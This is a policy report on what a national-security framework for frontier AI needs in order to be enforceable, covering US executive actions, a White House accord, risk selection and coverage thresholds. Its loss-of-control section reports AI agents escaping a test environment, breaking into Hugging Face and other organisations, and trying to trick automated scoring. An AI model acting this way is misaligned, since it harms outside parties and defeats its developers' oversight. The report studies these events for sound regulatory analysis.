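# What a national-security framework for advanced AI must specify to be enforceable

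## What a national-security framework for AI is, and what makes one enforceable

A national-security framework for artificial intelligence (AI) is a set of rules that a state uses to limit the gravest dangers of the most capable AI systems. Engineers and lawmakers call these systems frontier models. They are general-purpose models that can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The companies that train them are called frontier developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have a clear lead in the United States, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank. Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft also build frontier models, as do DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China. "Frontier" is a relative term, so the models it describes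 keep changing, which makes it hard to use in a law that has to say exactly whom it covers.

Most AI law has aims other than national security. The United States has no comprehensive federal AI statute, and the states have legislated instead. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) lists state laws on hiring software, chatbots, privacy and deepfakes. A law on hiring software addresses harm that is common but limited in each case, so the regulator can wait for complaints, study them and adjust the rule. A national-security framework addresses a few dangers too large to wait for a first case and learn from it, such as an AI-assisted attack on a power grid, help with a biological weapon, or loss of control, in which an AI system acts outside its authorised scope and its developer cannot promptly stop it. These are usually called catastrophic risks, meaning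 foreseeable risks of mass death, mass injury or very large damage, with thresholds that differ from law to law. A careful law also allows the state to act only on the risks it lists.

Another difference is secrecy, because a test of how well a model breaks into military networks is also partly a guide to breaking into them. The people who run it therefore hold security clearances and cannot show the public their work. Foreign adversaries also complicate matters, since they may build rival systems beyond the law's reach or steal a model by copying its weights, the learned numbers that make it up. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares frontier models to sensors, lasers and avionics, goods with both civilian and military uses that exporting states control together under the Wassenaar Arrangement.

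Regulators can measure a model's training compute, test what the finished model does, or inspect its safeguards. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, measured in FLOP (one FLOP is one operation). Safeguards are the technical and organisational measures that reduce the model's risk. In the United States, the government's civilian testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. An independent evaluator is an outside body that tests a model or audits its developer.

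### Six questions

A framework can list all these dangers without obliging anyone to act. It becomes enforceable when an official, a company's lawyer and a judge, each reading the text alone, would agree on what must happen next. The six questions below are this report's own test of enforceability, not a legal standard.

1. Who is bound? A company should be able to tell from the text whether it is covered, without asking.
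2. What fact triggers the duty? The trigger might be the size of a training run, a test result or an incident. "Serious concern" is not a fact.
3. Who measures it, and how? Two competent testers should reach the same answer.
4. Who decides, and by when? A review without a deadline can hold a product back for ever, or lapse with nobody having read the file.
5. What follows a breach?
6. How can a decision be challenged and ended? This covers appeal, but also expiry: a restriction should stop when its reason does.

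A framework must set consequences for breach, because without them it is only advice. It must also provide a route of appeal, so that the power of whoever holds office has limits. The American regime at the end of 2026 does neither. Its written rules carry no sanctions, and companies have no route to appeal the sanctions they do fear, which lie outside those rules.

### Executive Order 14409

The regime began with an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order is mostly about cybersecurity, and it followed Anthropic's announcement in April of Mythos, a model unusually skilled at hacking. According to Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, the White House had cancelled a signing ceremony for an earlier draft hours before it was to start, reportedly after calls from David Sacks, the administration's former AI and crypto czar, and other technology leaders. The revised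 version that Trump signed twelve days later gives the government 30 days with a new model, down from 90 in the earlier draft.

Section 3 of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), covers frontier models. Several agencies build a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". After consulting other officials, the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, determines the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Participation is voluntary for developers. A developer may ask whether a model still in development meets the definition, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get the model early to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

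Those 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, not before public release. Just Security, another legal publication, points out that the order sets no limit on how long a model can then stay restricted to those partners.

Under section 3(c), none of this authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", so a developer that declines to take part breaks no rule. If a developer takes part and the results alarm the NSA, the order gives no official the power to block the release. Under section 5(c), the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court, so a company that believes the NSA has misjudged its model has no claim under the order.

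The trigger is also narrow. The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities, so a model that was poor at hacking but very good at helping someone make a pathogen would fall below the threshold.

A separate weakness is who applies the threshold. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and judges models against it, with no outside party to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, carry out the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers' fees. The Federation concedes that the extra step would take time and money. Funding is already uncertain. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing appropriations, and the Treasury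 had made no specific request for 2027 funds for the software-vulnerability clearinghouse that the order requires it to set up.

### The unpublished framework of August

The order gave the agencies 60 days to design the voluntary framework, which covers how a developer hands over a model and how the government protects it. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the work was complete but gave no details, CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework, which policymakers had expected to read. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), the official said the administration would not necessarily "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating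 companies would receive the details.

Outsiders know about the framework's contents only from people who attended briefings and spoke to reporters. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models (those whose weights the developer does not release) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national-security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, it limits which employees may use the model, requires high-security storage and calls for detailed access logs. Various officials share the review, and no single office is in charge. The administration encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible to the version they plan to release.

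The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it restricts them once they are released. This exclusion may not last. In *SCOOP*, Mitchell (2026) reported for the Daily Signal that officials told companies at the 4 August briefing that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models.

So the framework gives some detail on how to handle a model securely but very little on which models it covers. A mid-sized developer cannot tell from public information whether the government would consider its next model covered. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a non-profit that wants binding federal rules, objected in a post quoted by Fortune (2026) that "if only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." Semafor reported industry concern that firms left out of the briefings may not volunteer for review because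 they know too little about it.

### Voluntary review or licensing in practice

Adam Conner, who heads technology policy at the Center for American Progress, argues that "voluntary" is the wrong word for these arrangements. He made the case for the think tank in August and again in Lawfare in October, in *The Many Open Questions* (2026), when the government had still not published the framework. He says a licensing authority sets the standard a product must meet and decides who may have it early and when it may go on sale. He thinks the administration now does all three for frontier models without explicit authority from Congress.

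Conner, writing for the Center for American Progress, argues that the events that followed the order together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step creates one. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to two Anthropic models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released its new model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July the press reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. Conner reasons that a company that has just watched a competitor lose its product will not treat a request as optional.

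People with quite different politics reached the same view. A writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, in *What Should Be Done* (2026), had called the order an involuntary pre-approval regime when Trump signed it, and thought the events of June confirmed this. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, used the phrase "de facto licensing" in August.

The evidence consists of two episodes, both from before the August framework existed. The government asked OpenAI to limit its release and OpenAI agreed, which shows pressure, but nobody has shown that there was an order behind it. Conner also calls the export controls a stark contradiction of the promise in section 3(c). He has a point about the policy, but the contradiction is harder to find in the text, because section 3(c) concerns only what section 3 authorises, and section 5(a) preserves every power that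 agencies hold under other laws. Although the order disclaims force, a company still faces a real sanction under export law, and no part of the order ties that sanction to a trigger, a deadline or an appeal.

### The White House Accord

The administration's second instrument is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that Trump and six executives signed on 29 September. It followed a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems. The executives came from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, as Hindustan Times noted in *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

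The Accord asks each company for four layers of control over the training and deployment of frontier models. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends), with attention to cyber, biological and chemical risks. The order lists only cyber risks. These controls should also keep the model from getting into technical systems in unintended ways. Second, an internal team checks that the controls work and gets faults fixed. Third, an independent external auditor or evaluator separately assesses whether they work. Fourth, an independent committee of the board of directors oversees all of this and receives the reports.

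The Accord is not legally enforceable and sets no penalty for violations, though Trump called it "morally binding". The auditor's reports go to the board. Neither Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) nor Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* mentions a duty to send the findings to the government or the public, although both go through the document layer by layer. The signatories said only that it may make sense "over time" to turn the measures into law. They also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards, which Crowell & Moring warn could raise antitrust concerns, since plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination to slow AI development.

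The Accord had no public timetable for two months. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and set one, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The wording is weaker for the board committee, which the companies "will aim to" have meet by the same January date to review compliance.

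Dates make a promise easier to check. If a company has not named an auditor by New Year, it will have visibly missed a deadline. But the order of the dates is odd, because the auditors are due a month before the minimum standards. Those standards are internal, so an auditor may begin work with no common standard to apply and later assess each company against that company's own standards.

Applied to the two instruments, the six questions give these answers:

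| Question | Executive Order 14409 and the August framework | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Who is bound? | Nobody. Developers of certain closed models may take part | Six companies, by promise |
| What fact triggers the duty? | A score above a classified cyber threshold, which opens an invitation | Training or deploying frontier models |
| Who measures it, and how? | The NSA and partner agencies, with a secret benchmark | The company's own team, then an auditor the company hires |
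| Who decides, and by when? | The NSA director designates. Access lasts up to 30 days, with no date for a verdict | A committee of the company's board. First dates fall on 31 December and 31 January |
| What follows a breach? | Nothing under the order | Nothing |
| How can a decision be challenged and ended? | No right enforceable in court, and no limit on the trusted-partner stage | No known procedure |

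An executive order issued the same day as the signing told federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence", so official American documents since then use the new term for the same technology. On 4 October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and two other senior officials. Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Bessent are also members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The Force is to consult groups ranging from AI companies to religious organisations (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*), and to report on risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about 1 February 2027. Its announced tasks include no power over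 developers.

### The case for voluntary rules, and the case against

The administration's reasoning starts from innovation. Section 1 of the order credits American leadership in AI partly to a refusal to burden the industry with regulation, and the White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presents cyber defence and global leadership as one programme. Speed is also part of the reasoning. The agencies finished a framework in 60 days, while Congress is still considering its bills. The order also aims to get strong models quickly to defenders, including rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. A licensing queue that kept a model from attackers would also keep it from these defenders.

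The administration also holds that much of the necessary law exists. Section 4 directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, under statutes on identity fraud, computer intrusion and wire fraud. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said at a summit in New Delhi in February that he favours regulation sector by sector, MeriTalk reported. Courts know criminal law, and it carries prison terms, but prosecution comes after the intrusion. Section 4 is also directed at whoever uses the AI, and does not require a developer to test a model or fix weak safeguards beforehand.

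Outside government, the James Madison Institute argues that coercion is unnecessary, because CAISI already evaluates models by agreement, and dangerous, because officials could hold a model hostage for political concessions. Anthropic and OpenAI have let the government test models before release since 2024. Their cooperation before the export controls of June 2026 is the best evidence for the voluntary approach, and cooperation since then is weaker evidence. OpenAI accepted the limited release of GPT-5.6 but objected that such government vetting should not become "the long-term default" (quoted by the risk-analysis firm RANE, 2026). It is hard to tell how much of its cooperation reflected willingness rather than caution.

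Critics who find the regime too weak object first that companies can decline to take part. Just Security argues that a voluntary system cannot "bind the developer who would rather not be bound", which may be a reckless company, one controlled by a foreign adversary, or one that used to cooperate but has changed its mind. The Congressional Research Service adds that the regime would also have gaps if the criteria for covered models were too narrow or the review too short to find the danger.

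Others find it too strong. Conner imagines a White House that secretly names one political party's committee a trusted partner before an election and refuses the other. He has no evidence that this has happened, but he argues that no published rule would prevent it. The lawyers whom Slaughter and May interviewed raise a milder version of this concern, that decisions may rest with a few people now that some senior officials have left. They mention that the Treasury Secretary reportedly took Amazon's complaint about Mythos although he did not directly oversee AI testing.

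A single statute could address both complaints by compelling the unwilling developer and limiting the official's power. Conner accepts that a government may need to restrict a model, and even that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. Some of the groundwork for such a law exists. Two days after the signing, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights observed in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order ruled out licensing but commissioned a government benchmark that can detect when a model crosses a dangerous threshold, which a mandatory regime would need. A statute that attached duties to that benchmark would have to settle how a company learns where the threshold lies, since agencies now share their assessments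 with developers only "as appropriate".

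## Choosing the risks that justify government intervention

The American benchmark measures only how well a model can hack, so a statute built on it could cover only cyber attacks. Before Congress writes duties for developers, it has to decide which other dangers the law should cover. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes four: biological weapons, cyber attacks, loss of control, and automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) has nearly the same list, but adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons to biological ones. The two competitors' agreement is weak evidence that the list is right, because both build frontier models and would be subject to the law. Drafters therefore need reasons for choosing these risks that don't depend on who proposed them.

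### Grounds for state action

Severity, as a ground for intervention, means the damage that one event or connected chain of events can do. An engineered epidemic would be severe in this sense because it would harm huge numbers of people at once. Fraud causes large total losses, but they are spread across many separate cases that banks, police and courts can handle individually.

Waiting for a first case and learning from it is unsafe when the harm is irreversible. A regulator can take that approach with hiring software, but nobody can recall a pathogen once it spreads, or a model once strangers have copied its weights.

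Economists call harm to people outside a transaction an externality. A company that buys a faulty coding assistant can demand a refund, sue or change supplier. A hospital that a criminal attacks using the same assistant has no contract with the developer and had no say in the assistant's safeguards. The developer and its customers may accept a level of risk that the hospital would refuse.

Some knowledge and powers belong only to a state. OpenAI names classified intelligence, expertise in defending against weapons of mass destruction, secure computing facilities and the ability to coordinate with other governments. A private tester without access to secret weapons research cannot tell how close a model's answers come to that research.

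These grounds support different kinds of rule. Severity and irreversibility are reasons to impose duties that apply before a model's release. Harm to outsiders is a reason to make those duties compulsory, since neither the buyer nor the seller bears the loss. If only a state has the relevant knowledge, that is a reason to give the work to a public agency instead of a private auditor. The grounds apply as follows to the four usual risks and to three that most proposals leave out.

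| Risk | Severity | Irreversibility | Harm to outsiders | What only a state has |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Possible mass death | Nobody can recall a spreading pathogen | Almost all victims | Secret knowledge of weapons |
| Cyber attack | High if it stops hospitals or power | Engineers can restore systems but not secrets | Most victims | Intelligence on hostile states |
| Loss of control | Limited so far, with no clear ceiling | Depends on whether anyone can shut the system down | Anyone the system can reach | Power to compel disclosure |
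| Automated AI research | None by itself, but may worsen the other three | Hard to undo once the better model exists | Indirect | Power to compare companies' confidential data |
| Fraud | Large in total, limited in each case | Courts can often order repayment | Many victims | Ordinary policing |
| Bias | Serious for the person affected | Courts can often correct the decision | People who did not choose the software | Ordinary discrimination law |
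| Job loss | Possibly very large | Slow to reverse | Workers with no part in the sale | Taxes, benefits and training budgets |

The table describes what each harm would involve if it happened, not how likely it is. The evidence on likelihood is much better for some risks than for others.

### Biological weapons

A model might help someone make a dangerous virus that they could not have made alone. Anthropic argues that the capabilities that speed up drug discovery could also make that cheaper and easier. Models do well on written biology questions, but laboratory work also takes practical skill, so a high score does not show that a model would help someone make a virus.

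The most direct evidence is a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks with or without AI help. The help had no significant effect on the main outcome, which counts against the claim that any member of the public with a chatbot is now close to a weapon. But a trial of 153 people can miss a modest effect, and a modest improvement in the odds could matter a great deal if many people tried. The trial also used models from mid-2025, more than a year behind the frontier at the end of 2026.

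The trial does not settle how much AI helps people who already have training and equipment. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' tests and risks, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were removed, but that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic was assessing its own product, and outsiders cannot repeat the most sensitive tests.

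So the case for listing biological weapons rests more on how bad the harm would be than on proof that current models make it more likely. That is enough to justify a duty to test. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would do more to settle whether they raise the risk than further argument about the old trial. Anthropic also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, watching for new outbreaks and stockpiling protective equipment, which would help even against an attacker who never used AI.

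### Cyber attack

The evidence on cyber attack is much stronger. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. In September OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra a Critical rating for cyber capability, the first of its models to reach the top of the company's scale. Companies have mixed motives for publishing such findings, since a frightening rating invites regulation but also advertises the product. But governments have reached a similar view. In June the heads of the cyber agencies of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned in a joint statement, reported by Gizmodo, that AI was rapidly changing cyber risk and that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

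After finding a flaw, an intruder must still get into a network, move through it and reach something of value. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, therefore tests models on a cyber range, a simulated network where an attack takes 32 steps, and counts how many steps each model completes. For an official deciding whether a model is dangerous, that count is more useful than a tally of flaws. But the test doesn't fully reproduce a real attack if the simulated network has no security staff to notice the intruder.

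Cyber capability is also unusual in how directly it helps defenders, because a model that finds a flaw for an attacker can find the same flaw for the software's owner. This affects how to write the rule, but cyber attack is still a risk that justifies government intervention.

A harder case arose in cryptography in late 2026. AI companies had privately told the US government about previously unknown weaknesses in encryption now in use, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. The NSA called these discoveries, together with progress in quantum computing, a "significant threat" and told operators of sensitive military and intelligence networks to move to stronger standards faster. But it also issued a calmer joint statement with the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security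 Agency, which said that recent AI advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptographic systems, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*.

ITPro's *Confused by warnings?* presented this as a disagreement between agencies. Steve Povolny, an executive at the security company Exabeam, told the magazine that the two statements were "answering different questions". He thinks well-implemented encryption is holding up today. But adversaries are already collecting encrypted traffic, hoping to read it later, so anything that must stay secret for a long time needs better protection now. Before the new findings, an executive order of 23 June had already warned of this practice in connection with quantum computers, according to a summary by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026).

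Outsiders cannot tell how serious the new weaknesses are, because neither the companies nor the government has described them. In the same week, Anthropic published a theoretical result about the newer algorithms that agencies are adopting to resist quantum computers. A US official told reporters that the NSA's warning was about a different discovery, though the two are easy to confuse.

The cryptographic findings score high on irreversibility and on knowledge that only a state has, but the remedy is to replace the encryption. A power to hold back the model would not protect data already stolen or stop a rival from finding the same mathematics. A framework can therefore recognise a risk as serious without making it a reason to restrict a model.

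### Loss of control

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems, when its AI agents broke out of the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to find out whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, and announced this on 21 July.

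OpenAI then asked two outside groups to study what the agents had done: METR, a Berkeley non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and that about 700 had taken part in the attack. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) noted that earlier accounts had put the number at one or two. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also reached other companies' systems, and OpenAI had failed to act on several warning signs. The behaviour had first appeared in OpenAI's research environment in May. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reported that OpenAI concluded alignment had failed as much as security had.

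At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed another such case, in which its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests that had been running in misconfigured environments since April.

The Hugging Face incident is more or less alarming depending partly on what the agents were trying to do. METR and Redwood concluded that the agents' main purpose was to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could trick it into accepting their answers. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved fairly cautiously. Both accounts can be true, because a system with no aim of doing damage can still break into a stranger's servers if this helps it finish a task. People who worry about loss of control have long expected this kind of behavior.

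The incident fits the definition of loss of control because the agents acted outside their authorised scope and OpenAI could not promptly stop an attack it did not know about. The attack also harmed a company that had no part in the test. But the harm was unauthorised access and exposed data, which is far less severe than a catastrophe. Forlini raises the possibility of a similar attack on a bank or a hospital, but nobody has shown how likely that is.

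OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring of agents and the isolation of its test systems, and both companies paused some of their work. The most useful detail for a drafter is that the failure happened in internal tests, so a law whose duties began at public release would not have covered it. The models ran without the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public products, and the lead model was a research prototype that the company had never released.

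### Automated AI research

Anthropic lists automated AI research as a risk because it could amplify the other three, although it does not injure anyone directly. If each generation of models helps to build the next, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement (RSI), dangerous capabilities may arrive faster than anyone can test for them. OpenAI thinks RSI may become the defining issue of frontier safety in the coming decade, and concedes that policymakers have no reliable way to measure progress towards it.

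Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports an eightfold increase in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity. Anthropic's index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads" rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, but Anthropic used its own models to do the rating.

People are not reliable judges of how much AI helps them either. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew of earlier research in which people overestimated how much AI had helped them. In the same month, METR (2026) reviewed the automated research section of Anthropic's February risk report and found that it did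 not adequately support its conclusion. METR criticised a staff survey that Anthropic had relied on, and noted that AI could speed up research substantially well before it automated all of it.

METR published better evidence on 5 November in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, its researchers studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, although they would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3. Their main measure, an index combining many benchmark scores, had grown since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

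METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reported that METR guessed AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but stressed how uncertain that number was. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think they could explain why it had lasted. Staff who used the best internal model estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Since the models were improving only twice as fast, either the staff were overestimating or most of their extra output did not turn into better models.

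Even the doubling is uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a secondary account, reports that METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on its method, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that Anthropic's early scores were too low, which would make its later growth look steeper than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The study also covers only one company. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although Anthropic's researchers described early signs that this might change soon.

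Readers also have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he defended the redactions on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a road map" for going faster. His second reason is serious, because publishing exactly how a company speeds up its research could worsen the risk that the publication is meant to reveal.

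Anthropic has set a warning threshold for itself, which is reached when AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. In August it reported that its models had not reached this threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders could hardly have noticed if they had. According to thezvi's commentary on the report, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at public models could have argued that the pace had not changed apart from a single jump, but the unreleased models made that position untenable.

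This gives the state a role that outside evaluators cannot fill through voluntary agreements alone. METR had access because Anthropic invited it, and Anthropic decided what it could publish. A public agency with a legal right to the same data from every frontier developer could compare companies and keep the details confidential. The evidence is strong enough to justify requiring developers to report that data. Whether it also justifies slowing any developer down depends on what the measurements show and on a threshold that someone other than the developer applies.

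### Why fraud, bias and job loss are usually left out

Anthropic addresses employment in a separate economic proposal and would leave child safety and consumer protection to the states. OpenAI would leave youth protection, environmental policy and AI education to the states. The four grounds mostly support handling fraud and bias outside a national-security framework, since courts can often order a remedy, prosecutors and regulators already have statutes to apply, and a classified testing programme would add little.

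Leaving out job loss is harder to justify. It could be very large and slow to reverse, and it would fall on workers who had no part in the sale, so on the four grounds it justifies state action better than fraud does. It should be left out because the framework's tools do not suit it. Testing before release can show whether a model writes working attack code, but not how many clerks it will displace, because that depends on what thousands of employers do over several years. Money for benefits and training would help the clerks, but a security agency does not control that money.

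Critics object that a list of catastrophes draws attention and money away from people whom AI is harming now. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and their co-authors made this argument in 2023, in reply to an open letter calling for a pause in training large models. Legislatures do have limited attention, but the argument is a better reason to pass additional laws on fraud, bias and work than to put these harms into a security statute. A closed list of security risks prevents an official from adding bias or misinformation to it in order to hold back a model for political reasons.

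The omission does real damage if the federal law also preempts, or displaces, state laws on the subjects it leaves out. In September a coalition that included Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and several AI safety groups wrote to Senate leaders, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). They asked for binding government safety standards on advanced AI and for states to keep the right to go further. They said child safety rules for chatbots deserved Congress's attention but did not include them in their minimum demands. So these consumer groups seem able to accept a short federal list if state law survives. Anthropic and OpenAI both propose limiting preemption to the safety matters the federal law covers.

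### The sceptics' case

President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, both opposed the industry-wide slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive called for in September, The Indian Express reported. Trump does recognize risks from AI. His order concerns AI-assisted hacking, and the Accord he signed mentions biological and chemical risks. But he disagrees about the remedy, and his administration has encouraged the companies to police themselves.

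David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, goes further and questions the motives behind the warnings. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gets its regulator to serve its interests. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that safety rules can protect incumbents. As in other industries, audits, secure facilities and compliance lawyers cost roughly the same whatever a company's size, so a company with billions in revenue can easily afford a bill that would ruin a small competitor. Two of the most detailed blueprints for federal rules also come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which would be the incumbents.

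The suspicion of self-interest fits OpenAI's blueprint better than Anthropic's. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block its models and fine it in proportion to its global revenue, which is an odd request from a company that only wants protection. OpenAI wants a mandatory government evaluation before release, but would leave the final decision to the developer and let a model go ahead if the agency missed its deadline. Even so, a warning can be true when the company giving it stands to profit. The best replies to Sacks come from those with nothing to gain from the rules, such as Hugging Face, whose servers the agents attacked, and the evaluators at METR, who take no payment from the companies they study.

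Sceptics have a stronger case when they argue from the evidence. The biology trial found no significant effect. The three federal bodies saw no immediate and widespread threat to encryption. The breaches of 2026 exposed data and embarrassed companies, and METR's doubling may turn out to be much smaller. The September letter stated that advanced AI now clearly presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks", which is more than these findings establish. They do establish that models can carry out serious cyber attacks, and that a leading developer failed to notice for a week that its own models had done so. A legislator who accepts only that much can still support mandatory testing and incident reports, while asking for more evidence before giving an official the power to stop a release.

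Ferguson's warning applies even if every risk on the list is real, because a rule can make the public safer and still entrench the companies that can afford to comply with it. Whether it does depends largely on who is covered. A duty that applies only to companies that train the most capable models costs a start-up nothing until it trains one, whereas a duty on everyone who builds on those models would cover thousands of small firms that cannot change how the models were trained.

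## Defining which developers and models are covered

A law that lists biological weapons among its risks binds no company until companies can tell whether their next model needs testing. The drafter must therefore specify how large a disaster the law aims to prevent, and then choose a fact that will trigger the law's duties and that an official can check before any disaster happens, such as the size of a training run.

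### How large a catastrophe

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House in July 2026. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, uses the same thresholds.

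Under the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, either casualties or damage above the threshold is enough, and serious injuries count as well as deaths. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state and international rules, instead summarises the American bills as requiring more than 50 to 100 deaths "and" more than $1 billion in damage. If a law required both, an epidemic that killed thousands but destroyed no property might fall outside it.

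Under the FRONTIER Act, the model must also have done one of three things: given help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; acted without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyber attack or to a crime such as murder or theft; or evaded the control of its developer or user. The first condition excludes information that people can find elsewhere in much the same form, but not information whose only other source is another foundation model (the bill's term for a broadly trained, general-purpose model).

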